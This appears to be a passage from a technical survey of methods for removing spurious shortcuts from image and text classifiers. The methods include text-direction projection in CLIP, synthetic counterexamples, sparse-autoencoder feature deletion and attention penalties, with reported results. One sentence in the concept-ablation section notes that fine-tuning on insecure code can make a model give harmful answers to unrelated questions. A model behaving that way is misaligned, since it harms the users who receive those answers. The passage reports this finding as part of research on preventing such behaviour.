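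Basu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images from each group with DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new subject from examples. They trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of synthetic images from every group, then retrained its last layer on real images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on a version where 99.9% of the birds have their usual background.

| Training | Original data | 99.9% usual backgrounds |
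|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7% | 29.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 23.5% |
| Images from unmodified Stable Diffusion | 74.6% | 69.9% |
| Images from DreamBooth | 89.3% | 82.4% |

Group DRO was slightly better on the original data, but it had almost no exceptions to reweight when they became extremely rare. For that version of the data, Basu and colleagues generated images of waterbirds on land with a model fine-tuned on images of waterbirds on water. Fine-tuning requires group labels, which CLIP could assign from a description.

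The approach was less reliable for faces. On UTKFace, where the task was to classify gender and the shortcut was age, using DreamBooth images gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 74.3% for standard training. DreamBooth's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and appearances. Fine-tuning a separate generator on each cluster of similar images raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

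### Classifiers that recognize synthetic images

As with rewritten reviews, a classifier may learn to stop relying on the shortcut only on synthetic examples. It would then still misclassify real waterbirds in forests.

The BiasEdit results are consistent with this. Its training set has two edited images for every original. The originals all have the usual background and successful edits have an unusual one, so if every edit succeeded, only a third of the images would have the usual background. A classifier that relied on the background and treated edited and real images alike should then do better on unusual backgrounds. The trained classifier was instead right on 91.5% of test images with usual backgrounds and 58.3% with unusual ones. It may have learned to distinguish edited images from real ones, but edits that failed to change the background could also explain the gap.

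Training on synthetic and real images in separate stages reduces the risk that a model learns to rely on artifacts in the synthetic images. Basu and colleagues first train on only synthetic images, with equal numbers from each group, so artifacts common to all of them don't help predict the label. Accuracy fell when they combined real and synthetic images in a single stage, which they attribute to differences between the two kinds of image. *From Fake to Real* (2023), an earlier method, retrains the whole network on real images in its second stage, which can bring the shortcut back. In Basu and colleagues' tests, it reached 69.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 74.6% when they used unmodified Stable Diffusion and retrained only the last layer.

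A developer who wants to train in one stage can use the same remedy as for text and redraw some of the ordinary photographs without changing their backgrounds, as Prabhu and colleagues did for their control.

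## Removing directions named by text from a model's representations

Reweighting and counterexamples both correct a classifier by changing its training data. A developer can instead edit the vectors that the model computes. Models like CLIP map text and images into the same vector space, so the vector for a phrase such as "water background" gives a direction to remove. Many of these edits need no training, so they suit zero-shot classification, where the developer uses CLIP directly as a classifier and has no training set to rebalance.

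### Subtracting one direction

Let $g(T)$ be the vector of text $T$. The shortcut direction is the difference between two descriptions, scaled to length 1:

$$v = \frac{g(\text{water background}) - g(\text{land background})}{\|g(\text{water background}) - g(\text{land background})\|}.$$

Taking the difference cancels whatever the two phrases have in common, such as the fact that both concern backgrounds. The edit then subtracts an image vector's component along $v$:

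$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v.$$

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, where the first is the core feature, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the second is the background, positive for water and negative for land. A waterbird on water is at (0.6, 0.8). If $v$ = (0, 1), the component along $v$ is 0.8, and removing it leaves (0.6, 0), which sets the background to zero and keeps the core feature unchanged.

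Text rarely gives exactly the right direction. "Water background" may also suggest waterbirds, which tilts $v$ toward the core axis. With $v$ = (0.28, 0.96), about 16 degrees off, the image's component along $v$ is 0.936, and removing it leaves (0.34, −0.10), so the core value falls by almost half. The image still counts as a waterbird here, but real vectors have hundreds of other components, which can more easily outweigh a smaller core value.

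The same tilt instead increases the core value of the exceptions. A waterbird on land, for example, moves from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.77, −0.22). A moderate tilt can therefore raise worst-group accuracy while weakening the classifier on ordinary images. If $v$ tilted all the way to (0.6, 0.8), the edit would reduce the waterbird on water to (0, 0).

Even a correct direction may not capture the whole shortcut. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) rejects this kind of edit as a way to remove gender bias, citing evidence that the bias remains in the distances between words after "neutralization". In bird photographs, reeds and boats could still indicate water after the edit. The paper also criticizes a cruder method, deleting the CLIP dimensions most associated with gender, because it loses useful information.

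### Editing the class texts

A class description can be biased toward a background before the model processes any image. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) found in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* that CLIP's vector for the landbird class had a similarity of 0.75 with the land description and 0.66 with the water description. The waterbird class had a similarity of 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water.

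One remedy is to name backgrounds in the prompts. Kim and colleagues wrote a prompt for each keyword, such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and averaged the prompts' vectors into one vector per class. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Words added to the prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 76.2% |
| Group names, such as "water" | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Keywords with positive CLIP scores, such as "ocean" | 61.7% | 80.0% |
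| Keywords with negative CLIP scores, such as "bird" | 45.4% | 72.9% |

The keywords came from the captions of images that another classifier got wrong, so this method needs some labeled images. The low-scoring keywords made the classifier worse, which suggests that the gain depends on what the words mean.

The reason the good keywords help is less obvious. If naming a forest only added the same vector to both class descriptions, the comparison between the classes would not change. Naming a background probably also replaces part of the background that "waterbird" implies by itself.

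*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts that list the four combinations of bird and background as separate options. With these prompts, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds dataset fell from 27.3% to 10.4% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% for ALIGN, a similar model.

Chuang and colleagues remove the background from the class vectors by projection. They put the vectors of the shortcut descriptions in the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiply each class vector by

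$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

This removes every direction spanned by the descriptions, including what "water background" and "land background" have in common, so it removes more than projecting out only the difference $v$. Because $P_0$ is symmetric, $(P_0 c) \cdot x = c \cdot (P_0 x)$ for a class vector $c$ and an image $x$. Projecting the class vectors therefore gives the same scores as projecting the images, unless the developer rescales the class vectors afterward.

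A few descriptions may give an inaccurate direction, so Chuang and colleagues also calibrate the matrix with pairs of prompts. "A photo of a waterbird with water background" and the same sentence with "land background" should have the same vector once the background is gone. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the two vectors in pair $k$, and $n$ the number of pairs. The calibrated matrix $P$ is the one that minimizes

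$$\|P - P_0\|^2 + \lambda \, \frac{\|P\delta_1\|^2 + \dots + \|P\delta_n\|^2}{n}.$$

The solution has a closed form, so it requires no training. It shrinks the directions along which the pairs differ, most of all those with the largest differences. The effect on worst-group accuracy was large:

| Edit | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
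| None | 39.6% | 75.9% | 45.3% | 72.8% |
| Plain projection | 48.1% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0% | 82.2% | 68.8% | 76.1% |

The two 61.4% figures also have identical average accuracies, so one may be a copying error. Plain projection also slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA for ViT-L/14.

### Letting a language model name the concepts

RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, also automates the description. It prompts ChatGPT for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds and gets answers such as "water background" and "land background". It then prompts for the true differences, which might be a short and a long beak. Each pair of answers gives one difference vector. RoboShot removes an image's components along the spurious vectors and doubles its components along the true ones.

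Adila and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a landbird over water, whose vector is 0.7 "water" plus 0.3 "landbird". The image scores 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so the model wrongly labels it a waterbird. The harmful vector is imperfect because it contains 0.1 "landbird" as well as 0.9 "water". Subtracting the image vector's component along it still leaves −0.02 "water" and 0.22 "landbird". The scores become −0.14 for waterbird and 0.14 for landbird, which corrects the prediction. Boosting the helpful component then raises "landbird" to 0.43.

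The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after RoboShot. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% → 54.4% | 72.7% → 80.5% | 82.1% → 86.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% → 45.2% | 74.3% → 82.6% | 79.8% → 83.9% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% → 41.0% | 77.2% → 83.4% | 77.1% → 73.8% |
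| AltCLIP | 35.8% → 54.8% | 79.7% → 77.2% | 82.6% → 89.5% |

Across five image data sets, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 17 combinations of model and data. The three combinations where it fell are all in this table. For ALIGN on Waterbirds, average accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 50.9%, which is close to guessing between two classes. The same direction can therefore help one model and harm another. Even where RoboShot helped the worst group, it could lower average accuracy, which fell from 88.7% to 79.9% for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds.

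Removing components helped more than boosting them on some data sets but not on others. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removal alone reached 50.4% and boosting alone 30.2%, but on PACS boosting alone was slightly better, at 84.2% against 83.7%. On chest X-rays, removal alone raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 41.8%, while boosting alone lowered it to 21.8%.

The results also depend on which language model names the concepts. Adila and colleagues tried three weaker language models and concluded that RoboShot still outperforms the unedited model. Their results support this on Waterbirds, but not across all four data sets. With the weaker language models, RoboShot did better than the unedited model in six of twelve comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. On PACS, it did worse with all three.

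Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026) later found in *BiPrompt* that the original RoboShot also made CLIP worse. On images of camels and deer with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 60.8%. Masking the background raised it to 87.2%, and BiPrompt, which adapts both the prompts and the visual input without a description of the shortcut, reached 92.8%. But those two methods separate the object from its background, so they assume that the shortcut is in the background, while a description can also name a shortcut that is part of the object.

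### Shifting images instead of projecting them

Projection removes a different amount from each image. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, argue that this distorts the distribution of image vectors and makes the result very sensitive to errors in the direction. Their method, TIE, subtracts the same vector from every image with the same background. For background $a$, with text direction $v_a$, the edit is

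$$x' = x - \lambda_a v_a,$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the average component along $v_a$ among images with that background.

If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common on water, at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), their average component along the same tilted direction (0.28, 0.96) is 0.768, so TIE subtracts (0.22, 0.74) from both. This moves the waterbird to (0.38, 0.06) and the landbird to (−0.82, 0.06). Their core values stay 1.2 apart, while projection would reduce that gap to 1.11.

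Shifting also has a weakness, because it subtracts the same amount whether a photograph shows a little water or a lot. With the correct direction and an average of 0.8, shifting would move a waterbird at (0.6, 0.3) to (0.6, −0.5), as if it were on land. Projection would move it to (0.6, 0).

TIE also requires the background label of every test image. A variant, TIE\*, uses CLIP to infer this label from the descriptions. If CLIP mistakes water for land, the shift moves the representation in the wrong direction and can strengthen the shortcut.

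Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these edits with their own method, DAT, in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*. The table shows worst-group accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14, except for the X-rays, which need a biomedical version of CLIP. FMoW is a set of satellite images with 62 classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | COVID-19 X-rays | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
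| No edit | 31.9% | 73.4% | 44.8% | 18.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 58.9% | 77.7% | 44.8% | 19.5% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 82.6% | 32.8% | 10.9% |
| TIE, true backgrounds or other shortcut labels | 78.8% | 84.6% | 52.2% | 20.2% |
| TIE\*, inferred labels | 61.6% | 82.0% | 50.2% | 19.8% |
| DAT, true labels | 83.3% | 84.9% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| DAT\*, inferred labels | 79.8% | 84.9% | 72.4% | 18.6% |

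RoboShot did worse than the unedited model on both specialist data sets. TIE\* improved on the unedited model in all four columns, but with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds it scored slightly lower, at 34.1% against 35.4%. The X-ray results are imprecise because the groups appear very small. For instance, 44.8% matches 13 correct answers out of 29, in which case one image would change the result by more than three points.

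DAT adjusts an image's similarity to each group description without changing the image vector. It compares the image with reference images from that group and lowers the similarity if the image lies in a sparse region, far from typical examples. If $s$ is the original similarity and $D$ measures sparsity, the new similarity is roughly $s / D^{\lambda}$.

DAT needs much more information than a description. On Waterbirds, it uses 56 reference images per group, which for waterbirds on land is every training example. DAT\* infers the backgrounds but still needs class labels for its reference images, so its lead over TIE\* doesn't show that it uses the text better. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nonetheless describe the method as zero-shot, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

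Baselines vary between papers here as well. Worst-group accuracy for unedited ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is 27.3% in Adila and colleagues' tests, 31.9% in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' and 45.3% in Chuang and colleagues'. Calibrated projection gained 23.5 points in Chuang and colleagues' original tests and 27 in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' newer ones, but its final accuracy was ten points lower in the newer tests.

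### Training on text in place of images

A shared space also lets a developer train an image classifier on sentences. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) introduces DrML, a method for classifiers that take CLIP vectors as input. The developer writes sentences that combine each class with different attributes, such as a waterbird in a forest, and runs their text vectors through the classifier. Since each sentence states its class, the errors show which attributes mislead the classifier. DrML then continues training the classifier on the vectors of sentences that mention those attributes. These sentences serve as counterexamples and avoid the faulty edits and visual artifacts of generated images.

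The method depends on text vectors behaving like image vectors, but they only partly do. In models like CLIP, image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, even when the text describes the image. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) discuss this separation, called the modality gap, in *When Language Overwrites Vision*.

In a simple case, each text vector equals the matching image vector plus a constant offset $m$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, the score of the text is

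$$w \cdot (x + m) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot m.$$

The offset adds $w \cdot m$ to every text's score. If $w \cdot m = 0.5$, an image with a score of −0.2 belongs to one class, but its matching text has a score of 0.3 and belongs to the other. The texts can stand in for images if $w$ is perpendicular to the offset, or if the developer first subtracts the average image vector from the images and the average text vector from the texts. RoboShot's difference vectors avoid the problem in this simple case because both texts have the same offset, which cancels.

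DrML analyzes when this transfer from text to images works. Its tests simulate failures in Waterbirds, faces and simple artificial shapes, and fine-tuning on the text vectors improved performance on the failing groups.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, instead retrain the layers that map CLIP's images and texts into the shared space. They use an open-vocabulary object detector to find attributes whose absence lowers accuracy. In ImageNet, for example, CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by more than 60 points when no baby was in the picture. A person then decides whether each attribute is a shortcut, since some are legitimate evidence, such as yellow for taxis.

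The training loss brings vectors from the same group together and pushes other groups away. For an example $i$, a member $p$ of its group and the other examples $k$ in the batch, each term has the form

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(i,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\text{sim}(i,k)/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Yang and colleagues apply such terms to classes and to combinations of class and shortcut. The text version needs only the shortcut's name, while the image version needs a shortcut label for each image.

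On Waterbirds, their CLIP ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 54.4% for standard training. But ordinary CLIP fine-tuning on the class names reached 77.1% without any description of the shortcut, so almost all of the 23-point gain came from that kind of fine-tuning. With a larger network, ordinary CLIP fine-tuning and the text-based version both reached 89.7%.

The description seemed to change which parts of the image influenced the ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues measured how well heatmaps of influential regions overlapped with the bird, relative to the heatmap of the competing class. In the worst group, the score was 0.13 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.50 with the text version of their loss. But accuracy barely changed, and heatmaps show only approximately what a model uses.

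*PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to write scene descriptions that contain the shortcut, then learns a projection from them with a contrastive loss. The loss also preserves the match between images and texts, which a fixed projection can disturb. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Deleting labeled features inside a model

Inside most language models, a phrase does not directly give a direction to remove. Researchers can work in the opposite order, finding directions first and describing them afterward. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large set:

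$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero for most features. A person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "female pronouns". Deleting feature $i$ means replacing $h$ with $h - a_i d_i$. Unlike projection, this subtracts only that feature's contribution, so it can leave intact other features that point partly in the same direction.

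Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with SHIFT, a method from their 2024 paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so there were no exceptions that reweighting could have emphasized. SHIFT first finds the features with the largest causal effect on the classifier's output. A person then reads the features' labels and example texts and deletes the features that concern gender. Afterward, the classifier relied mainly on profession. Retraining its last layer with the features still deleted brought its accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

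Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes directions earlier. The developer identifies directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the model's internal vectors throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. No deletion is needed when the model runs afterward. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a test with such code, the method reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data.

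Both methods depend on accurate labels. A feature labeled "female pronouns" might also respond to hospital settings, and deleting it would then remove evidence about nursing. Testing accuracy after each deletion can reveal such damage only if the test data include the affected cases.

Deleting features can also work where asking the model to ignore a shortcut fails. *debiaSAE* (2024) tested PaliGemma, a model that takes images and text, on matching captions to pictures of people at work. On one data set, the best of several prompts that asked for fairness left the score at 0.58, while the best edit to sparse-autoencoder features raised it to 0.69. The paper picks the best edit separately for each data set, which favors the edits somewhat.

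A deletion can also target a component larger than a direction. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) finds and disables the attention heads in CLIP that carry the shortcut. Attention heads are units that move information between parts of the image. The paper reports a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other training-free edits.

In models that generate text about images, removing directions can help even when no one has named a shortcut. Saini and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the vectors of ordinary captions and removed them from the image vectors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 35.2% to 29.8%. On average, the edit also more than halved how often a model reported absent objects that commonly appear with dining tables, such as cups. These directions come from general caption statistics, so a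 developer can't use them to target a specific association.

One variant of PURGE, a method from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), starts from named cues. A language model proposes things that often appear with an object, and a detector checks each image for them. If the object is a boat and the cue is water, training preserves correct answers on images of boats without water and lowers the probability of answering "boat" on images of water without boats. This changes the model's weights, unlike subtracting a direction at test time. Training doesn't use images with both boats and water, so the developer must check separately that the model still recognizes boats on water.

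## Training constraints on attention and explanations

A developer can also correct a classifier during training by adding a term to the loss that grows when the classifier relies on the wrong part of the input. Words can identify the right part ("a photo of a bird") or the wrong one ("corner patch"). The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{expl}}(\theta),$$

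where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The term $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the model's explanation departs from the description. An explanation here means a set of scores, one per pixel or word, that estimate how much each affects the prediction.

### Penalizing input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a loss of this kind in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. For a model with the score $2x_1 + 3x_2$, the gradient is (2, 3). If $x_2$ is the shortcut, the penalty is $3^2 = 9$, and training can reduce it by shrinking the weight on $x_2$.

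In the general case, a person marks the irrelevant values in each example $n$ with a mask $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if value $d$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. With $\hat{y}_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{n} \sum_{d} \left( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2.$$

The loss doesn't reward large gradients in relevant places, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

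Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Standard training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. With the squares masked, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits. Reweighting could not have helped, because every training image contained the shortcut.

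The method can work when only a small share of the examples have masks. In a toy task where two rules fit the data equally well, the network always learned the same one. Masking the pixels for that rule in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the other. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 in total were enough.

Choosing $\lambda$ is harder because validation images often contain the shortcut too, which makes accuracy on them a poor guide. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size. A tenfold difference did little harm, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the network did no better than guessing.

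### Descriptions of the object

Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work. GALS, a method that Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) introduced in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, produces them from a phrase. For Waterbirds, it compares each training image with "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" in CLIP. A technique called Grad-CAM then finds the image regions that raise the similarity. GALS averages the two resulting maps and scales the values to lie between 0 and 1. For a batch of $m$ images, with map $A_i$ for image $X_i$ and classifier output $y$, the penalty is

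$$L_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \frac{dy}{dX_i} \, (1 - A_i) \right|,$$

added up over the pixels. If the map gives a pixel 0.9, only a tenth of its gradient counts toward the penalty.

These phrases describe the object, not the background, so a developer can use GALS without knowing what the shortcut is. CLIP only has to find the bird. It doesn't need to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, a task on which its worst-group accuracy was 43.5% when Petryk and colleagues used it directly as a classifier.

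The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on a version in which every training bird appears against its usual background. The attention branch network learns its attention maps without any text.

| Training | 95% usual backgrounds | 100% usual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| Classes weighted by frequency | 73.7% | 34.8% |
| Attention branch network | 65.0% | 41.6% |
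| GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% |

On the usual version of Waterbirds, GALS gained only 3.5 points over standard training, and each method's results had a spread of more than 2 points across ten runs. GALS gained 22 points when the training images contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Petryk and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on balanced validation images, which Waterbirds provides but real projects seldom have.

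Petryk and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the prompts matters. When every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, the training labels fit "classify the bird" and "classify the background" equally well. They kept the training images but changed the prompts to phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", then tested the network on classifying backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 72.9% for standard training. The prompt can therefore steer the network toward either task, although a later section covers evidence that random attention targets can help as much as correct ones.

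The gains for some groups can come with lower accuracy for others. In classifying apparent gender in photographs, with prompts such as "a photo of a person", GALS raised accuracy for women from 66.8% to 74.2% but lowered it for men from 83.6% to 79.8%.

A description of the classes can also act on the network's internal vectors without saying where to look. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. Their explicit method runs a description of each class through a language model and trains the image network so that similarities between images match those between the descriptions. For a batch of $N$ images, the added term is

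$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} \left( \text{sim}(z_i, z_j) - \text{sim}(e_{y_i}, e_{y_j}) \right)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $e_{y_i}$ is the vector of its class description.

With only two classes, this term uses very little of the information in the descriptions. Two waterbird images have the same description, so their target similarity is 1, and a waterbird and a landbird have a fixed target, such as 0.7. Details about beaks or feet affect the network only through this second target.

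Gowda and colleagues also tried an implicit method, which passes the image vectors through a frozen block of a language model before classification. No text enters the network, so any gain comes from the block or from other changes in training, including a different optimizer. The table shows accuracy on the hardest group in Waterbirds and in a version of CelebA where almost everyone with blond hair is a woman.

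| Training | Waterbirds on land | Non-blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 27.7% |
| Explicit | 18.2% | 47.7% |
| Implicit | 20.2% | 53.8% |

Example heat maps for both methods highlight the bird instead of the background, but the networks misclassify about four out of five waterbirds on land.

### Descriptions that name the shortcut

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) describe both the object and its surroundings in *Learning to Look*. They give a vision-language model, WeCLIP+, the foreground prompt "digit" and a list of background prompts. For Decoy MNIST the list includes "corner patch" and "box", which name the shortcut. The model turns these prompts into a map $M$ of where the digit is. Training compares $M$ with the classifier's own map $S$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

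$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{p} S_p \log \frac{S_p}{M_p},$$

averaged over images. Both maps sum to 1 over the pixels $p$. The penalty is large when the classifier attends to places where $M$ is close to zero. For the first 13 of 30 passes through the data, the network trains only on this penalty, and the classification loss comes in afterward.

Accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose from 52.8% to 96.2%. The method of Ross and colleagues, which needs masks marked by people, reached 99.0% in the same comparison. To choose $\lambda$, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi multiplied validation accuracy by $1 - L_{\text{expl}}$. This score rewards agreement with the map as well as accuracy, but when the divergence exceeds 1, the score is negative and higher accuracy lowers it. At a divergence of 1.5, a classifier with 90% accuracy scores −0.45 and one with 50% accuracy scores −0.25. The settings they chose had positive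 scores.

*Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4V to identify shortcuts. GPT-4V lists what it sees in the training images of a class and states which items are part of the object. A streetlight, for example, is not part of a vehicle. The method then measures how much each listed item influences the classifier. An item that isn't part of the object counts as a shortcut if it influences the classifier at least as much as the least influential item that is.

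For each shortcut, the method generates or retrieves images of the shortcut alone. The added loss term trains the model to distinguish these images from the class, without using a map. If the model treats a streetlight as evidence of a vehicle, it will mistake pictures of streetlights for vehicles, and the loss will rise.

Tian and colleagues added this term to three ways of fine-tuning CLIP on a few examples per class. Across three data sets, accuracy on test images without the named shortcuts rose by 3.1 to 5.5 points. Accuracy on the full test sets changed by −0.2 to +1.4 points. The method selected the images without shortcuts by their dissimilarity to the shortcuts GPT-4V had named, so the test doesn't cover shortcuts that GPT-4V missed.

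The results also depended on which items the method treated as shortcuts. On classes absent from training, accuracy was 77.4% with the method's own rule for choosing shortcuts. It was 76.2% with a threshold of zero, which lets in many harmless items, and 74.8% with a threshold so high that few items qualified. The high threshold also led to fewer added images, which may explain part of the difference.

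*RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) finds shortcuts without a verbal description. It groups similar image regions, such as flowers in photographs of butterflies, and identifies the groups that contribute to errors. A loss on regions then trains a vision-language model to ignore them. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 8.2%. A person has to look at the regions to learn what the shortcut is.

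### Explanations for text classifiers

In text, the simplest description of a failure is a list of words. Hate speech classifiers often react to the name of a group, regardless of what the sentence says about the group. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) adds a penalty that pushes the importance of such names toward zero. A replication, *Reproducibility Report* (2021), notes that on the NYT dataset the lower false-positive rate came with poor detection of hate speech. A classifier can avoid false positives by rarely predicting hate, so this method needs testing for both false positives and false negatives.

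In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let people explain that a word matters only in some contexts, which a list can't express. An annotator sees a sentence, the model's prediction and the importance of each word. For example, a sentiment model labels "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive and gives "distressing" little importance. The annotator writes that "than" has a negative word immediately before it and a positive word immediately after it, and that the importance of the negative word should increase.

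A parser turns the explanation into a logical rule, which the program applies to unlabeled sentences. Exact matching would find only sentences with the same words. Soft matching also accepts similar ones, so the rule covers "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". It also tolerates small differences in distance. If the rule allows a distance of $d_{\text{ref}}$ words and the actual distance $d$ is greater, the condition scores

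$$z = \max\left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{ref}}}{|d_{\text{ref}}| + 1}\right)^2,\ 0\right).$$

If the limit is two words and the actual distance is five, the condition scores 0.75. The program combines two conditions by adding their scores and subtracting 1, so if the second condition scores 0.9, the match scores 0.65. The cutoff was between 0.55 and 0.7, depending on the data.

In its simplest form, a phrase's importance is the change in the model's output from removing the phrase. The penalty is the squared difference between this importance and a target, which is 0 if the annotator wants the phrase to matter less and 1 if the annotator wants it to matter more. The method can also adjust interactions between phrases. For example, if removing "parasites" lowers the hate score by 0.7 when the sentence names a group, but by only 0.1 when the name is hidden, the interaction between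 "parasites" and the name is the difference, 0.6.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on classifiers trained on the hate speech data set HatEval and applied to posts from the social network Gab. In 80 minutes, annotators read 212 posts and wrote 34 explanations, which soft matching extended to 370 posts. The rules also label the posts they match, and with exact matching about 75% of these labels were correct. The table shows F1 scores on Gab posts and a bias score (lower is better), which adds up how much the false-positive rate for each group name differs from the overall rate.

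| Training | BERT, F1 | BERT, bias | RoBERTa, F1 | RoBERTa, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.4 | 124.3 | 30.9 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary labels, same annotation time | 40.7 | 175.1 | 40.8 | 185.2 |
| Importance penalties only | 37.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 15.9 |
| Importance penalties and labels from rules | 46.1 | 15.3 | 44.7 | 97.8 |
| All Gab labels | 52.5 | 98.0 | 50.6 | 263.2 |

The penalties alone reduced bias for both models, whichever of the two data sets the classifiers came from. Adding labels from the rules raised F1 further, but for RoBERTa it also raised bias above the uncorrected level on both data sets. Fine-tuning on all the Gab labels gave the best F1 but, for RoBERTa, also the worst bias, so a higher F1 on the new posts is poor evidence that the model relies less on group names.

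### Shortcuts that overlap the object

An attention map can separate a bird from the water behind it, but not a digit from its color. *Learning to Look* includes a test on ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own color in training and the colors are reversed at test time. Standard training and the method of Ross and colleagues both had 0.1% accuracy. The digit's pixels carry both its shape and its color, so penalizing reliance on the rest of the image doesn't help.

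Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi reached 64.9% accuracy by reducing each map to a thin band along the digit's outline. Their prompts for this task didn't mention color. The researchers added the band themselves to favor shape, so the gain depended on knowledge that the prompts didn't contain. This accuracy is still far below what simple networks reach on ordinary digits.

Petryk and colleagues give the example of classifying a person's age when age correlates with race in the training data. GALS would not apply here because both are visible in the same face. The method of Tian and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it looks for shortcuts only among things that aren't part of the object. A counterfactual edit is more suitable for a shortcut such as hair color.

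### Inaccurate maps

A classifier trained with an inaccurate attention map learns to attend to the wrong parts of the image. CLIP's maps in GALS have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, so a map of a small bird also includes some of its surroundings. The maps sometimes missed the meat on a crowded plate or highlighted the background of a bird photograph, and the trained classifier also failed to ignore the distractions. Petryk and colleagues expect longer descriptions, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table", to cause more problems.

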